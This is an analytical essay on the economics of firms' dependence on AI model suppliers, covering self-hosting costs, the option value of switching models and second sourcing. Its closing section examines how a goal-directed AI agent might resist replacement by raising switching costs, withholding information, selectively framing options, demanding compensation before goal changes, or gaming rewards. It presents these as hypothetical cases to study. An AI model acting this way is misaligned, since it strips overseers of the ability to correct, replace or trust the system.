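### What ownership costs

Williamson (2014), in *The limits of firms*, asked why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more, since it could leave each division alone and intervene only when that helps. Grossman and Hart replied that an owner can't make a binding promise to intervene only when it helps, because residual rights are the powers that nobody could specify in advance. In Hart's example, the mine manager needs her new boss's permission to try a better way of running the mine, and he can demand part of the gain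 for giving it. She therefore has less reason to look for improvements.

*Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (Organizations and Markets, 2006) describes two other costs that Williamson added. Managers who have sold their equipment take less care of it, and a buyer who has promised them the division's profits can use accounting to reduce those profits. An in-house AI team could have similar problems. It has one captive customer, so it loses no business if its service is slow, and head office can cut its budget once the system works.

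Economists dispute how well the theory fits large companies. *Theory of Firm Scope* (Hart and Holmstrom, 2002) reports the criticism that it describes owner-managed firms better, because the chief executives in a large merger often own little of either company. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) argues that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The engineer who tunes the insurer's prompts owns neither the prompts nor the computers, so self-hosting may not change her incentives at all, though it does change whether an outside company can switch off her work.

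Hart also points out that buying the mine is worth little if only its current manager can run it, since the manager could then demand a huge raise for digging the cleaner coal. A company that has downloaded a model is in much the same position if only one of its engineers can keep it running.

### Four degrees of control

A company can choose among four degrees of control over its model:

- Hosted model: a supplier runs the model for many customers and charges for each request.
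- Dedicated hosting: the supplier reserves machines for one customer but still operates them.
- Self-hosting: the company downloads open weights and runs them on computers that it owns or rents.
- Own training: the company produces the weights itself.

The table shows what happens to each threat. Dedicated contracts differ, so that column describes a fairly good one.

| Threat | Hosted model | Dedicated hosting | Self-hosted open weights | Own training |
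|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise by the model's supplier | remains | returns at renewal | removed | removed |
| Withdrawal of the model | remains | returns at renewal | removed | removed |
| Silent update | remains | removed if the contract fixes the version | removed | removed |
| Supplier's usage rules | remain | remain | only the licence remains | removed |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | indirect | indirect | direct | direct and larger |
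| Ageing of the model | supplier offers successors | supplier offers successors | company must find a successor | company must train a successor |
| Dependence on a few staff | small | small | large | largest |
| Fit to one model's behaviour | remains | remains | remains | remains |

The last row matters most to a company that has adapted its work closely to a model. Self-hosting wouldn't reduce the $155,000 the insurer would have to spend to change models, but it would let the insurer choose when to spend it, because no supplier could retire the old model.

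Weights are also useless without computers to run them. Hart and Moore showed that complementary assets like these should have one owner. Their example is a yacht whose galley belongs to one person and whose hull belongs to another. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Taboga reports that even its developer, Moonshot AI, had too few computers to meet demand and so paused new subscriptions within days of the release.

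A company can usually rent the computers, though, because many firms offer similar ones. VoxEU explains that being able to shop around is worth more than owning an asset if contracts are complete and neither side has investments specific to the relationship at stake. Renting standard computing capacity comes fairly close to meeting those conditions, except during a shortage.

Self-hosting doesn't protect users from government restrictions on the models they run. In June 2025, US senators introduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using AI developed by companies linked to foreign adversaries. The bill, which Congress had not passed by August 2026, would apparently cover a Chinese model even if an agency ran it on its own machines. Taboga adds that a downloaded model comes with no indemnity and no company to hold liable, protections that many banks and hospitals require.

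### When self-hosting pays for itself

Suppose a supplier charges $3 per million tokens. Running a comparable model in-house costs $150,000 a month for machines and staff, plus $0.50 per million tokens. The two cost the same when

3T = 150,000 + 0.5T,

where T is millions of tokens a month. That gives T = 60,000, or 60 billion tokens a month.

The answer depends heavily on the hosted price. The next table uses the July 2026 list prices that Taboga collected and assumes that 90% of tokens are input. The in-house costs are the same invented figures as before, and a model as large as Kimi K3 might well cost more to run.

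| Hosted model | Weights | Price per million tokens | Break-even, tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $14.00 | 11 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $7.50 | 21 billion |
| Kimi K3 | open | $4.20 | 41 billion |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2.40 | 79 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.70 | 125 billion |

Choosing a model and choosing whether to host it are separate decisions, and comparing the bill for an expensive closed model with the cost of running an open one in-house mixes them. Suppose a company uses 50 billion tokens a month. Fable 5 would cost it $700,000, GLM-5.2 run in-house would cost $175,000, and GLM-5.2 hosted by a provider would cost $85,000. All of the saving comes from changing the model, and self-hosting then adds $90,000 a month.

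A company that hosts its own model pays for the machines whether or not it uses them. If its staff work 50 hours a week, the machines may be idle 70% of the time. A supplier can fill those hours with other customers' work. Williamson said a firm gives up this advantage of scale when it stops buying from outside.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 generated about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of tests, roughly twice the median for other models. If the in-house model in the first example needed twice as many tokens as the hosted one, the break-even would rise from 60 billion to 75 billion tokens.

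A company might still pay extra to avoid hold-up, but $90,000 a month is a lot for that protection. The insurer's supplier could extract at most about $155,000, less than two months of the extra cost. The bank could lose up to $3 million over three years, or about $83,000 a month, but only if its supplier won every negotiation.

A cheaper protection is to use an open-weight model that several companies host. Taboga notes that once DeepSeek published R1's weights, the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for the model. If one host raises its price, the insurer can move to another and keep its prompts, tests and staff skills. It can also store its own copy of the weights for almost nothing, in case every host drops the model.

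Self-hosting makes more sense for a company with a very large and steady workload, or with data it cannot legally send to an outside provider. Small models also lower the fixed cost. OpenAI's GPT-OSS family includes models that run on a consumer graphics card, and some of Google's Gemma models run on phones. These small models may be good enough to sort mail but not to decide a disputed claim.

### How far open models lag, and who uses them

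Until July 2026, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. It scored about five points below the best closed model. Kimi K3 then entered the index in third place with 57 points, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place.

A gap in points doesn't translate directly into months, and it changes whenever either side releases a model. Klotz argues that a company hosting its own model falls further behind because it tends to get improvements later. The lag matters more for some jobs than for others. If an open model already reads routine claims well enough, the insurer loses little by not having the newest closed one.

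Speed can matter as much as quality. In Taboga's comparison, GLM-5.2 produced 177 tokens a second, Fable 5 produced 73 and Kimi K3 produced 33. An insurer that answers customers live might therefore choose the weaker open model, GLM-5.2, over the stronger one.

In Yaron's survey of developers, 94% of respondents used closed models and 45% used open-weight ones. More than nine in ten users of open models also used closed ones, so fewer than 5% of respondents could have relied on open models alone. Only 5% put openness among their top three considerations when choosing a model. The respondents were not a random sample, and one of Yaron's partners in the survey was Vercel, which sells access to many models.

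These figures measure use, not self-hosting. Open-weight models reached 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August, but other companies hosted those models. Respondents in Yaron's survey bought model hosting more often than any other layer, so many users of open models probably don't run them themselves. Competition among hosts gives these users some protection, but a host can still stop serving them.

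### Models taken in-house

Bloomberg, a well-known example of a company that trained its own model, announced BloombergGPT in 2023. It trained the 50-billion-parameter model about equally on financial documents and general text. Bloomberg had full control of the model, but later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, a general-purpose model that companies could rent from OpenAI, did better on several standard financial tests. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks before Bloomberg's announcement.

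Public institutions may accept a weaker model in return for control. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer. No foreign company can withdraw it. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but the gap suggests how hard it would be for a small country to keep up. The supercomputer uses Nvidia chips, so Switzerland still depends on an American supplier for the next version.

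PayPal, by contrast, cut back its fine-tuning. That seems to be the more common choice, since most respondents in Yaron's survey did no fine-tuning. Lindy reportedly moved from Claude to DeepSeek, but changing models does not mean that it took the model in-house.

### Does building software with AI reduce dependence?

Klotz is more optimistic about ordinary business software. Many companies rent their applications as online services and find them hard to leave. If AI makes programming cheap, these companies can build their own applications and own the code. They would then depend on an AI supplier to write and maintain it, but Klotz considers this dependence milder because several suppliers offer similar coding models and a company can move its code from one to another.

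Suppose the insurer stops renting a program that schedules inspectors' visits and has a coding model write a replacement. The finished program runs without the model, so if the supplier withdraws the model, the insurer can keep scheduling visits and use a rival's model for the next change. Bun's code likewise remained usable when export controls made the model that had translated it unavailable.

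The argument is much weaker for a program that calls a model every time it runs, as the insurer's claims system does. Even if the insurer owns all the code, changing models may take it weeks of engineering, as it did for most companies in VentureBeat's survey. Owning the code therefore protects the insurer against its old application supplier but not against the model supplier.

Even ordinary code can leave the insurer dependent if nobody on its staff understands it. In Yaron's survey, 59% of respondents feared that today's AI-written code would create long-term liabilities, and 29% named the loss of technical skill as a negative effect, more than named any other. A company whose staff don't understand its code can switch coding models freely but still needs one, so it has replaced dependence on a supplier with dependence on AI.

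Klotz also warns that using an outside coding model lets the supplier see a company's source code and business logic. The company can avoid this by hosting a coding model itself, but it may then get worse code.

Klotz has not tested the argument on real companies and limits it to simple internal tools and programs that set a company apart from its competitors. For regulated or critical systems, such as a bank's core accounts, Klotz recommends buying, partly because established suppliers have already done the certification. The scheduling program is therefore a good candidate for building in-house, as long as the insurer keeps someone who can read the code.

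## What the ability to replace an AI system is worth

Economists' other classic remedy for hold-up is for the buyer to leave the model with its supplier but remain able to replace the model. Maintaining that ability costs money every year, and the buyer may never use it. Economists value it as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business action later.

### Why a reversible choice is worth more

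When a firm can't undo an investment and will know more later, investing today means giving up the chance to wait for better information. Pindyck called this "killing" an option. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) gave the first detailed account of why such a firm is misled if it simply subtracts an investment's cost from its expected returns, as managers often do. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

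A choice that a company can reverse is worth more than its expected return alone, because the company can drop it if it turns out badly. An AI system that the company can replace cheaply is therefore worth more than an otherwise identical one that it can't.

The option to replace an AI system has four parts:

- Underlying value: what the rival system would be worth to the company, minus what the present one is worth.
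- Exercise cost: the switching cost.
- Volatility: how far the underlying value may move before the company decides.
- Expiry: the last date on which the company can still switch, for example because the rival then withdraws its offer.

### A rival that will probably be worse

Suppose a company will learn within a year whether a rival's next model suits its work. There is a 30% chance that the rival will be worth $6 million more than the present model over the next three years, and a 70% chance that it will be worth $4 million less. The rival's expected advantage is

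0.3 × $6 million − 0.7 × $4 million = −$1 million,

so a simple forecast says not to prepare for a switch.

But the company will switch only if the rival turns out better, which has a 30% chance of happening and would be worth $6 million before switching costs. If the company has prepared, switching costs $1 million, and its expected gain is 0.3 × (6 − 1) = $1.5 million. If it has not, switching costs $5 million, and its expected gain is 0.3 × (6 − 5) = $0.3 million. Being prepared is therefore worth $1.2 million, minus the cost of staying prepared. It would be worth the same even if the rival might turn out to be $40 million worse, because the company would then keep its current system.

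If the chance of a better rival is only 10%, the two gains are $0.5 million and $0.1 million, so readiness is worth $0.4 million. In both cases, the value of readiness is the chance of switching times the $4 million that preparation saves. This calculation holds only if the unprepared company would switch too. If the better rival were worth $3 million more, an unprepared company would keep its current system, and with a 30% chance of such a rival, readiness would be worth 0.3 × (3 − 1) = $0.6 million.

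A company may also lose its current model, as the Pentagon did. If it still needs an AI system, it then has to pay the switching cost, even when the rival is worse. The table adds a 10% chance of losing the model.

| Chance that the rival is better | Value of readiness, no forced exit | Value with a 10% chance of forced exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0.40 million |
| 10% | $0.40 million | $0.76 million |
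| 30% | $1.20 million | $1.48 million |

The risk of a forced exit matters most to companies that are happy with their model. They have little reason to expect to switch by choice, so nearly all the value of being ready to switch comes from the possibility that they will have to.

### Switching now or waiting

Switching is also an investment that the company can't easily undo, so McDonald and Siegel's advice to wait can apply to it. Suppose a better rival already on sale would bring $6 million more than the present model over three years, including $1 million in the first six months. A still better model has an even chance of appearing in six months, and it would bring $10 million more than the present one over the remaining two and a half years.

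| | Switching costs $5 million | Switching costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Switch now | $1 million | $7 million |
| Wait six months | $2.5 million | $6.5 million |

The unprepared company gains 6 − 5 = $1 million by switching now. It would then gain nothing from the later model, which would add $5 million and cost $5 million to adopt. If it waits, it has an even chance of gaining 10 − 5 = $5 million and otherwise gains nothing. The prepared company should switch now because it can afford to switch again later.

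Rapid progress in AI can give a company with high switching costs a good reason to skip a better model. Some companies that stay with an old model may be doing so for this reason.

### The formula for exchanging one asset for another

In the 1970s, Margrabe, in *The Value of an Option to Exchange One Asset for Another*, derived a price for the right to swap one asset for another. Carr (1988), in *The Valuation of Sequential Exchange Opportunities*, restates the formula with its assumptions:

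option value = V × N(d₁) − D × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V ÷ D) + σ²T ÷ 2] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

V is the present value of the asset the owner would receive, D is the value of the asset it would give up, and T is the number of years until expiry. N(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and N(d₂) is the risk-adjusted probability that the owner makes the swap. The formula is the average value received minus the average value given up, counting only cases in which the swap happens.

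The volatility σ measures how much the ratio of V to D moves in a year. It depends on each asset's own volatility and on the correlation ρ between them:

σ² = σ_V² + σ_D² − 2ρσ_Vσ_D.

If two models are each worth $10 million to a company, σ is 40% and the option lasts a year, then d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is −0.2. The option is worth 10 × 0.579 − 10 × 0.421, or about $1.6 million, even though neither model has an expected advantage. Margrabe noted that such an option is both a call on one asset and a put on the other. The option to switch models therefore gains value if the rival model improves or the current one gets worse, which protects the company against its own supplier's decline.

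Margrabe's formula leaves out switching costs. A rough fix is to add them to D, the value given up. The next table shows the result for the two $10 million models over one year.

| Volatility | Option if switching costs $1 million | Option if switching costs $5 million | Value of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.4 million | less than $0.1 million | $0.4 million |
| 30% | $0.8 million | $0.1 million | $0.7 million |
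| 40% | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |
| 60% | $2.0 million | $1.1 million | $0.9 million |

The value of being ready to switch levels off at high volatility because the rival's advantage is then often large enough that an unprepared company would switch too.

These figures are only rough for AI systems. Carr assumes markets with no transaction costs, constant volatility, and terms of exchange that everyone knows in advance. A company doesn't know its switching cost in advance, and if older IT projects are a guide, that cost has a fat tail. The value of a model also tends to jump when a competitor releases a new one, whereas the formula requires it to move smoothly.

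The formula also assumes that neither asset pays anything out before expiry. Margrabe proved that, under that assumption, the owner of such an option never uses it early. But a better AI system brings in money every month, so a firm that waits to switch loses that income. Carr points out that the method works for business investments if traded assets can offset their risk, but nobody trades the value of a particular model to a particular insurer. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing which way the value moves than for setting a budget.

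### How volatile the market for models is

According to Epoch AI, a research organization, 17 models led its index of AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. That is about 7.4 changes a year. If each change moves the relative value of a company's model and its rival by 10%, up or down at random, the yearly volatility is

10% × √7.4 ≈ 27%.

The 10% is a guess, because points on the index don't convert into dollars for an insurer. Some changes in which model ranks first also mean very little. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the index and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and the margin of error for each spanned more than ten points.

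Prices give another estimate of volatility. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index of list prices per token for models of constant capability. The index fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, though the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 59%. February and September 2025, when several new models arrived, together accounted for half the fall. Two drops of that size in 18 months imply a volatility of about 22% a year.

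Both estimates partly measure the value of new models that offer more for the money, so adding them would count that value twice. A volatility of 20 to 30% seems reasonable for 2025, which makes readiness worth between $0.4 million and $0.7 million in the table above. Prices seem calmer in the first half of 2026, since Zhu's index did not fall between January and July.

Customers who stayed with the same model received little of the fall in prices. The list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data, and customers got the rest of the decline by moving to newer models. Epoch AI earlier found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Those figures are based on the cheapest model that reaches the score at any given time, so a company could have had the full savings only by switching each time a cheaper one appeared.

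A lower token price may not lower the bill, however. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell. Kimi K3's list prices were 70% below Fable 5's, but in Taboga's comparison, running it through the same tests cost only 57% less because it used more tokens.

Companies can plan for a steady fall in prices, so it doesn't count as volatility. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, while flagship prices follow no steady decline. Buyers of flagship models therefore face more uncertainty about price, which makes the option to replace their model more valuable.

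Correlation between suppliers' models reduces all of these values, because a company gains little from being able to leave a supplier that soon matches every rival. If two suppliers' models each have a volatility of 50% and move independently, σ is 71%. If they improve almost in step, with a correlation of 0.9, σ falls to 22%.

The low rate of actual switching suggests that the suppliers do move fairly closely together. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which 11% of teams had changed model providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. In the small case above, an 11% chance of switching makes readiness worth about $0.44 million. The true figure for a prepared company is probably higher, because some of the teams that stayed would have moved if switching had been cheaper.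 Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in how loyal AI customers appear.

### Paying for a second source

In second-sourcing, a supplier lets another company make the same product. IBM insisted on this when it chose Intel's processor for its personal computer, and AMD became a second maker.

The economists Andrea Shepard (1987) and Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini (1988) explained why a supplier might invite a competitor. Customers who expect the supplier to exploit them later, like the bank in an earlier section, will invest too little in using its product. Farrell and Gallini showed that future competition lets the supplier commit to a fair price, and Shepard made a similar argument about quality.

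Selling one AI model through several cloud companies only partly protects customers, because the developer can still withdraw it from all of them, whereas it can't take back weights it has published. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's open models have "anchored" Chinese API prices since early 2025, even for customers who never switched. It explains this with bargaining theory, in which a believable outside offer limits what a supplier can charge even if nobody accepts it.

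A buyer can arrange its own second source by testing another company's model on the same job. JPMorgan designed its AI portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, so that it could switch between outside models. Morgan Stanley chose a close partnership with OpenAI alone. According to Costa, each additional supplier requires another security review, another data agreement and another set of documents to check against the regulations. Splitting the work may also cost the buyer a volume discount.

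Using the second model for everyday work can recover some of this cost. In an example with invented success rates, Costa sends every support ticket to a cheap model, then passes the tickets that model fails to resolve to a better one.

| | Cost per ticket | Tickets resolved | Cost per resolved ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | $0.24 | 75% | $0.32 |
| Cheap model, then better model | $0.26 | 86% | $0.31 |

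The 86% figure holds only if the better model does as well on the cheap model's failures as on ordinary tickets, and those failures are probably harder. If the better model could resolve everything the cheap one can, the pair would resolve only 75%, at $0.35 each, and the better model alone would be cheaper. The pair also only partly protects against losing the better model, since the cheap one resolves just 45% of tickets by itself.

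### Designing for replacement

A company can also lower its exercise cost when it designs the system. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argued in *Design Rules* (2000) that a modular design, in which engineers can change one part without changing the others, gives a company a separate option to replace each part.

Suppose new versions of a company's model and its agent platform are each equally likely to be worth $4 million more or $4 million less than the old ones. If the company has to replace both or neither, it gains only when both new versions are better, which happens a quarter of the time, so the option is worth 0.25 × 8 = $2 million. If it can replace them separately, each option is worth 0.5 × 4 = $2 million, and together they are worth $4 million.

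*Why every enterprise needs an AI model exit strategy*, a TechRadar article by the head of the healthcare AI company Autonomize AI, recommends keeping business rules separate from model calls and maintaining tests that don't depend on any one model. It also recommends running the same workflow on several models before a switch is necessary, to reveal hidden dependencies. The advice is sound, though the claim that none of it requires an expensive rebuild comes from someone who sells AI systems.

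Modularity is harder to achieve with models than with computer hardware, because two models that fit the same interface can behave differently. It also has an ongoing cost, because a company that avoids a supplier's special features, such as hosted memory, may get a weaker system. If that lowers the value of a $10 million system by 5%, the company loses $0.5 million, which is more than being ready to switch is worth when the chance of switching is 10%.

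AI coding tools can also tie a system to one supplier without anyone choosing it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examined which companies' services coding models build into software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google services for the main component in 149 of 197 runs, and those services then made up about 90% of the provider choices in later files. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 favoured its maker's ecosystem in 27% of runs, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in under 5%. Keeping to one provider within a project is often sensible, but a person should make the first choice because later ones tend to follow it.

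### How the option decays

Preparation to replace an AI system goes out of date. The second supplier retires the model that the company tested, the company changes its rules without updating the tests, and the engineer who arranged the trial leaves. If the alternative is human work, staff also lose the skill to do it.

Suppose a company spends $350,000 a year on upkeep to hold its switching cost at $1 million, and that half of the remaining saving disappears each year without upkeep. The switching cost would then rise to $3 million after one year of neglect and $4 million after two. If the company has a 30% chance of switching each year, the value of readiness falls from $1.2 million to $0.6 million and then $0.3 million, so the upkeep is worth paying for. At a 10% chance, a year without upkeep loses only $0.2 million of value, so the company does better to let its preparation lapse.

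A company may also be unable to switch when many others need to do so at once. Hopkins and colleagues warn that whole industries may depend on the same few suppliers. If one of these fails, its customers will all turn to the same alternatives, which may not have enough computing capacity. A tested second model is then of little use unless the company has a contract that reserves capacity for it.

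Managers who expect to move on soon have reason to neglect readiness to switch, even when it saves money on average. At a 20% yearly chance of switching, three years of upkeep cost $1.05 million and save an average of $2.4 million. But the chance that no switch happens in those three years is 51% (0.8³). A manager who then leaves will have spent $1.05 million and saved nothing, while one who skipped the upkeep will look thrifty. A company can correct for this by paying for readiness from a central budget and measuring it with a yearly trial switch.

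### When readiness costs more than it is worth

Many companies have too little at stake to justify much preparation for a switch. The insurer from earlier sections could change models for $155,000. If it had a 30% chance of switching in a given year, preparation that cut that cost by $100,000 would be worth only $30,000 a year. Klotz considers dependence on AI suppliers fairly mild. If that is true for more than code, most companies will be able to afford to leave a supplier without having prepared.

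A rival's lead may also be too short to justify switching. In the small case, the better rival was worth $6 million over three years, or $2 million a year. If the present supplier catches up in seven weeks, the rival's advantage is worth only about $270,000, and even a prepared company would lose money by spending $1 million to switch. Unprepared companies also benefit when other customers are prepared, because a supplier that charges everyone the same price must set it low enough to keep those who can leave.

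Companies can also buy less than full readiness. The next table compares four levels of readiness for a company with a $5 million switching cost, using invented upkeep figures. Each of the last three columns shows a year's upkeep plus the expected cost of switching.

| Preparation | Upkeep a year | Switching cost | 3% chance of switching | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 million | $0.15 million | $0.50 million | $1.50 million |
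| Up-to-date tests and records | $0.10 million | $3 million | $0.19 million | $0.40 million | $1.00 million |
| Regular trials of a second model | $0.35 million | $1 million | $0.38 million | $0.45 million | $0.65 million |
| Two models running side by side | $0.80 million | $0.2 million | $0.81 million | $0.82 million | $0.86 million |

A company that is very unlikely to switch should do nothing, and one with a 10% chance of switching should keep its tests current without paying for regular trials. Running two models side by side is never the cheapest option in the table, but the table leaves out the cost of an interruption. A bank whose customer service would stop for several days while engineers brought in the second model could easily lose more than the extra $450,000 a year.

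## Assumptions that fail when the system pursues goals of its own

A company that runs two models side by side pays for the ability to drop either one. This calculation, like the earlier ones, treats a model as something buyers and suppliers bargain over. A motor affects whether a factory keeps it only by how well it runs, but an AI agent that writes code, keeps records and advises managers could affect that decision in many other ways.

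Whether an AI system would act to stay in use depends on its goals. A goal-directed system chooses actions by their expected effect on some outcome, which may be one nobody intended it to pursue. Suppose an insurer's claims agent aims to settle as many claims as possible. It can't settle any once the insurer switches it off, so staying in use serves that goal, as it would serve most others. An agent can favor staying in use for this reason without having feelings or a survival instinct.

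The economics of dependence makes at least seven assumptions that are safe for motors but may fail for such a system.

| Assumption | What rests on it |
|---|---|
| Opportunism belongs to the contracting parties, not the asset | A contract with the supplier protects the buyer |
| Specificity results from the parties' investments | The buyer can limit its dependence by investing less |
| The party with leverage wants something with a price | Hold-up ends in a deal |
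| Ownership confers control | Owning the asset is a remedy |
| Information about exit costs does not come from the asset | The buyer can judge when to leave |
| Courts and reputation discipline bad conduct | An incomplete contract is safe enough to sign |
| Alternative suppliers are independent of the incumbent | A second source is a remedy |

### Goals that nobody intended

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) traces unintended goals to the same problem that leaves contracts incomplete. Developers train a system partly with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, and they can't write one that gives the right score in every situation. Like companies writing contracts, they fail to foresee some situations, leave out others to save effort and can't measure everything that matters. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing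 game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

Employees arrive with interests of their own. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, but a conflict of interest still arises whenever the goal it has learned differs from what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it scores well on its own reward at people's expense. A "strongly strategic" system would also protect that reward, for example by withholding information from people who might change it or by evading shutdown. They considered strongly strategic systems speculative in 2018, but later experiments have made them less speculative.

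Researchers still don't know what lasting goals current systems have, if any. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which language models chose as if they had consistent preferences, and other work that questions whether those preferences are stable. The seven assumptions may therefore hold for one system and fail for another.

### A strategic actor outside the contract

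Williamson assumes that the opportunists are the people who sign the contract, so his remedies apply to them. The claims agent is not a party to any contract, and it could give the insurer's staff misleading reports while the supplier honours every term of its own contract. The supplier may not know that this is happening.

Economists who model AI agents often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent sides with one party. *Delegation Rights* (2026) treats a user and the user's agent as a coalition that bargains with an online platform. If the platform can block agents whenever it likes, the coalition invests too little in its workflows because it expects the platform to take part of the return. The bank has the same problem with its supplier. The analysis works as long as the agent shares the user's goals. If it doesn't, the user also has a hold-up problem with the agent. *Delegation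 Rights* proposes protecting only agents that meet verifiable safety and accountability requirements, which helps to the extent that someone can verify the agent's conduct.

An agent that faithfully pursues its assigned goal can also weaken a contract. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a contract option that the two sides could later renegotiate. The option had raised investment in an earlier experiment with people, but it did not protect investment when two language-model agents played the game. The agents were supposed to maximize profit, so the result is not evidence of unintended goals. It suggests that some contracts work partly because people are less ruthless than the theory assumes.

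### Specific investments at someone else's expense

In the standard theory, fear of hold-up limits dependence. The bank in an earlier section invested only $1 million in fitting its work to a model, although $4 million would have been best for the bank and its supplier together. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, showed that investment is too high, rather than too low, if the person who gains from specificity is spending someone else's money. They give the example of a secretary who uses the employer's time to design a filing system that nobody else can understand.

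The bank's investment can illustrate their model. An outlay of x million dollars again yields 4√x million. Suppose a manager chooses x, and a replacement could get only 2√x from the same assets. The board pays the manager a quarter of the difference, or 0.5√x, and he owns 20% of the shares. Since he bears a fifth of his own pay as a shareholder, his total gain is

0.2 × (4√x − x) + 0.8 × 0.5√x = 1.2√x − 0.2x,

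which is largest at x = 9.

| | Best for the firm | Best for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4 million | $9 million |
| Net gain before his pay | $4 million | $3 million |
| His pay | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Left for shareholders | $3 million | $1.5 million |

In this model, only the manager's shares limit overinvestment. An AI agent also spends its employer's money when it builds its own tools, organizes its own notes and recommends what to connect next, but it owns no shares, so that limit would not apply to it.

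Shleifer and Vishny add that an investment can entrench someone only if it is hard to reverse. Hiring more workers doesn't protect a manager, because a successor can dismiss them. Similarly, clean claims data wouldn't protect an AI agent, but years of notes that only that agent can interpret might.

The effect on replacement is easy to formalize. Suppose a firm replaces its system whenever the gain g from a better one exceeds the switching cost S, and g is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $10 million. With both in millions of dollars, the probability of replacement is

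P(g > S) = (10 − S) ÷ 10.

The probability that the firm switches is 80% if S is 2, and 30% if the system's own actions raise S to 7. The firm's expected gain from being able to replace the system is (10 − S)² ÷ 20, which falls from $3.2 million to $0.45 million. Of the $2.75 million it loses, $1.5 million comes from paying an extra $5 million in the 30% of cases where it still switches. The other $1.25 million comes from better systems that it no longer finds worth adopting.

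A manager who looks only at the final figures would see ordinary lock-in. If S is $7 million and the rival would bring $5 million, the firm is right to stay. Its mistake was not asking earlier why S was rising. How much a rise matters also depends on the rivals available. If they were all worth either less than $2 million or more than $7 million, raising S from $2 million to $7 million would not change the firm's choice.

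AI may also lower S. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI will do the work of migration, so lock-in will last only where a company can't export its data history or its partners refuse to move. If $5 million of a $7 million switching cost is labour and AI makes that labour 90% cheaper, S falls to $2.5 million and the probability of replacement rises to 75%. A firm can rely on this saving only if it doesn't need the incumbent system to do the migration.

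### Leverage that money can't buy off

Hold-up usually ends in a deal because the supplier wants money. The bank and its supplier can split $3 million, and both prefer that to ending the relationship. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that people sometimes hold out for things they value more than money. A goal-directed system might not value money at all, in which case paying its supplier more would not change what the system does.

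Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers may have to "buy out" a strongly strategic system before it will accept a new goal. When people renegotiate a contract, the party that wants the change pays the other to agree, and the old contract sets the starting point. A payment to the system would have to count under its old goal. Suppose the claims agent expects 10,000 points under its present reward function, but a change would cut that to 4,000, measured by the same function. Developers would have to credit it with 6,000 points to make it indifferent.

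Such a scheme gives the system a reason to increase the compensation it would need. If it first finds a way to earn an expected 15,000 points under the old function, the compensation rises to 11,000. Designers who foresee this can choose the first reward function so that later changes require little compensation. They can also try to build a system that is uncertain what people want and therefore treats a correction as useful information. These results are mostly theoretical, and the researchers whom Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite on resistance to change were not optimistic. An insurer that rents its model could not provide the compensation, because the developer controls the training.

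### What an owner can control without good information

An insurer that runs a model on its own machines has the right to switch it off, whatever the model's goals, just as the power plant in Hart's example could dismiss the manager of a mine it owned. To use that right well, the insurer needs to know when to switch the model off.

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal power to sign off. For example, if the insurer asks its AI system to list options for next year's claims platform and the system shows managers only the three weakest of five, they can vote freely and still end up with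 a poor platform.

Closer supervision can also discourage initiative. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an agent has less reason to investigate anything if it expects a well-informed boss to overrule it. A boss can therefore get more initiative by staying uninformed. Staying uninformed is dangerous with a strongly strategic system, because the system may also have a reason to withhold the information people need to decide whether to switch it off.

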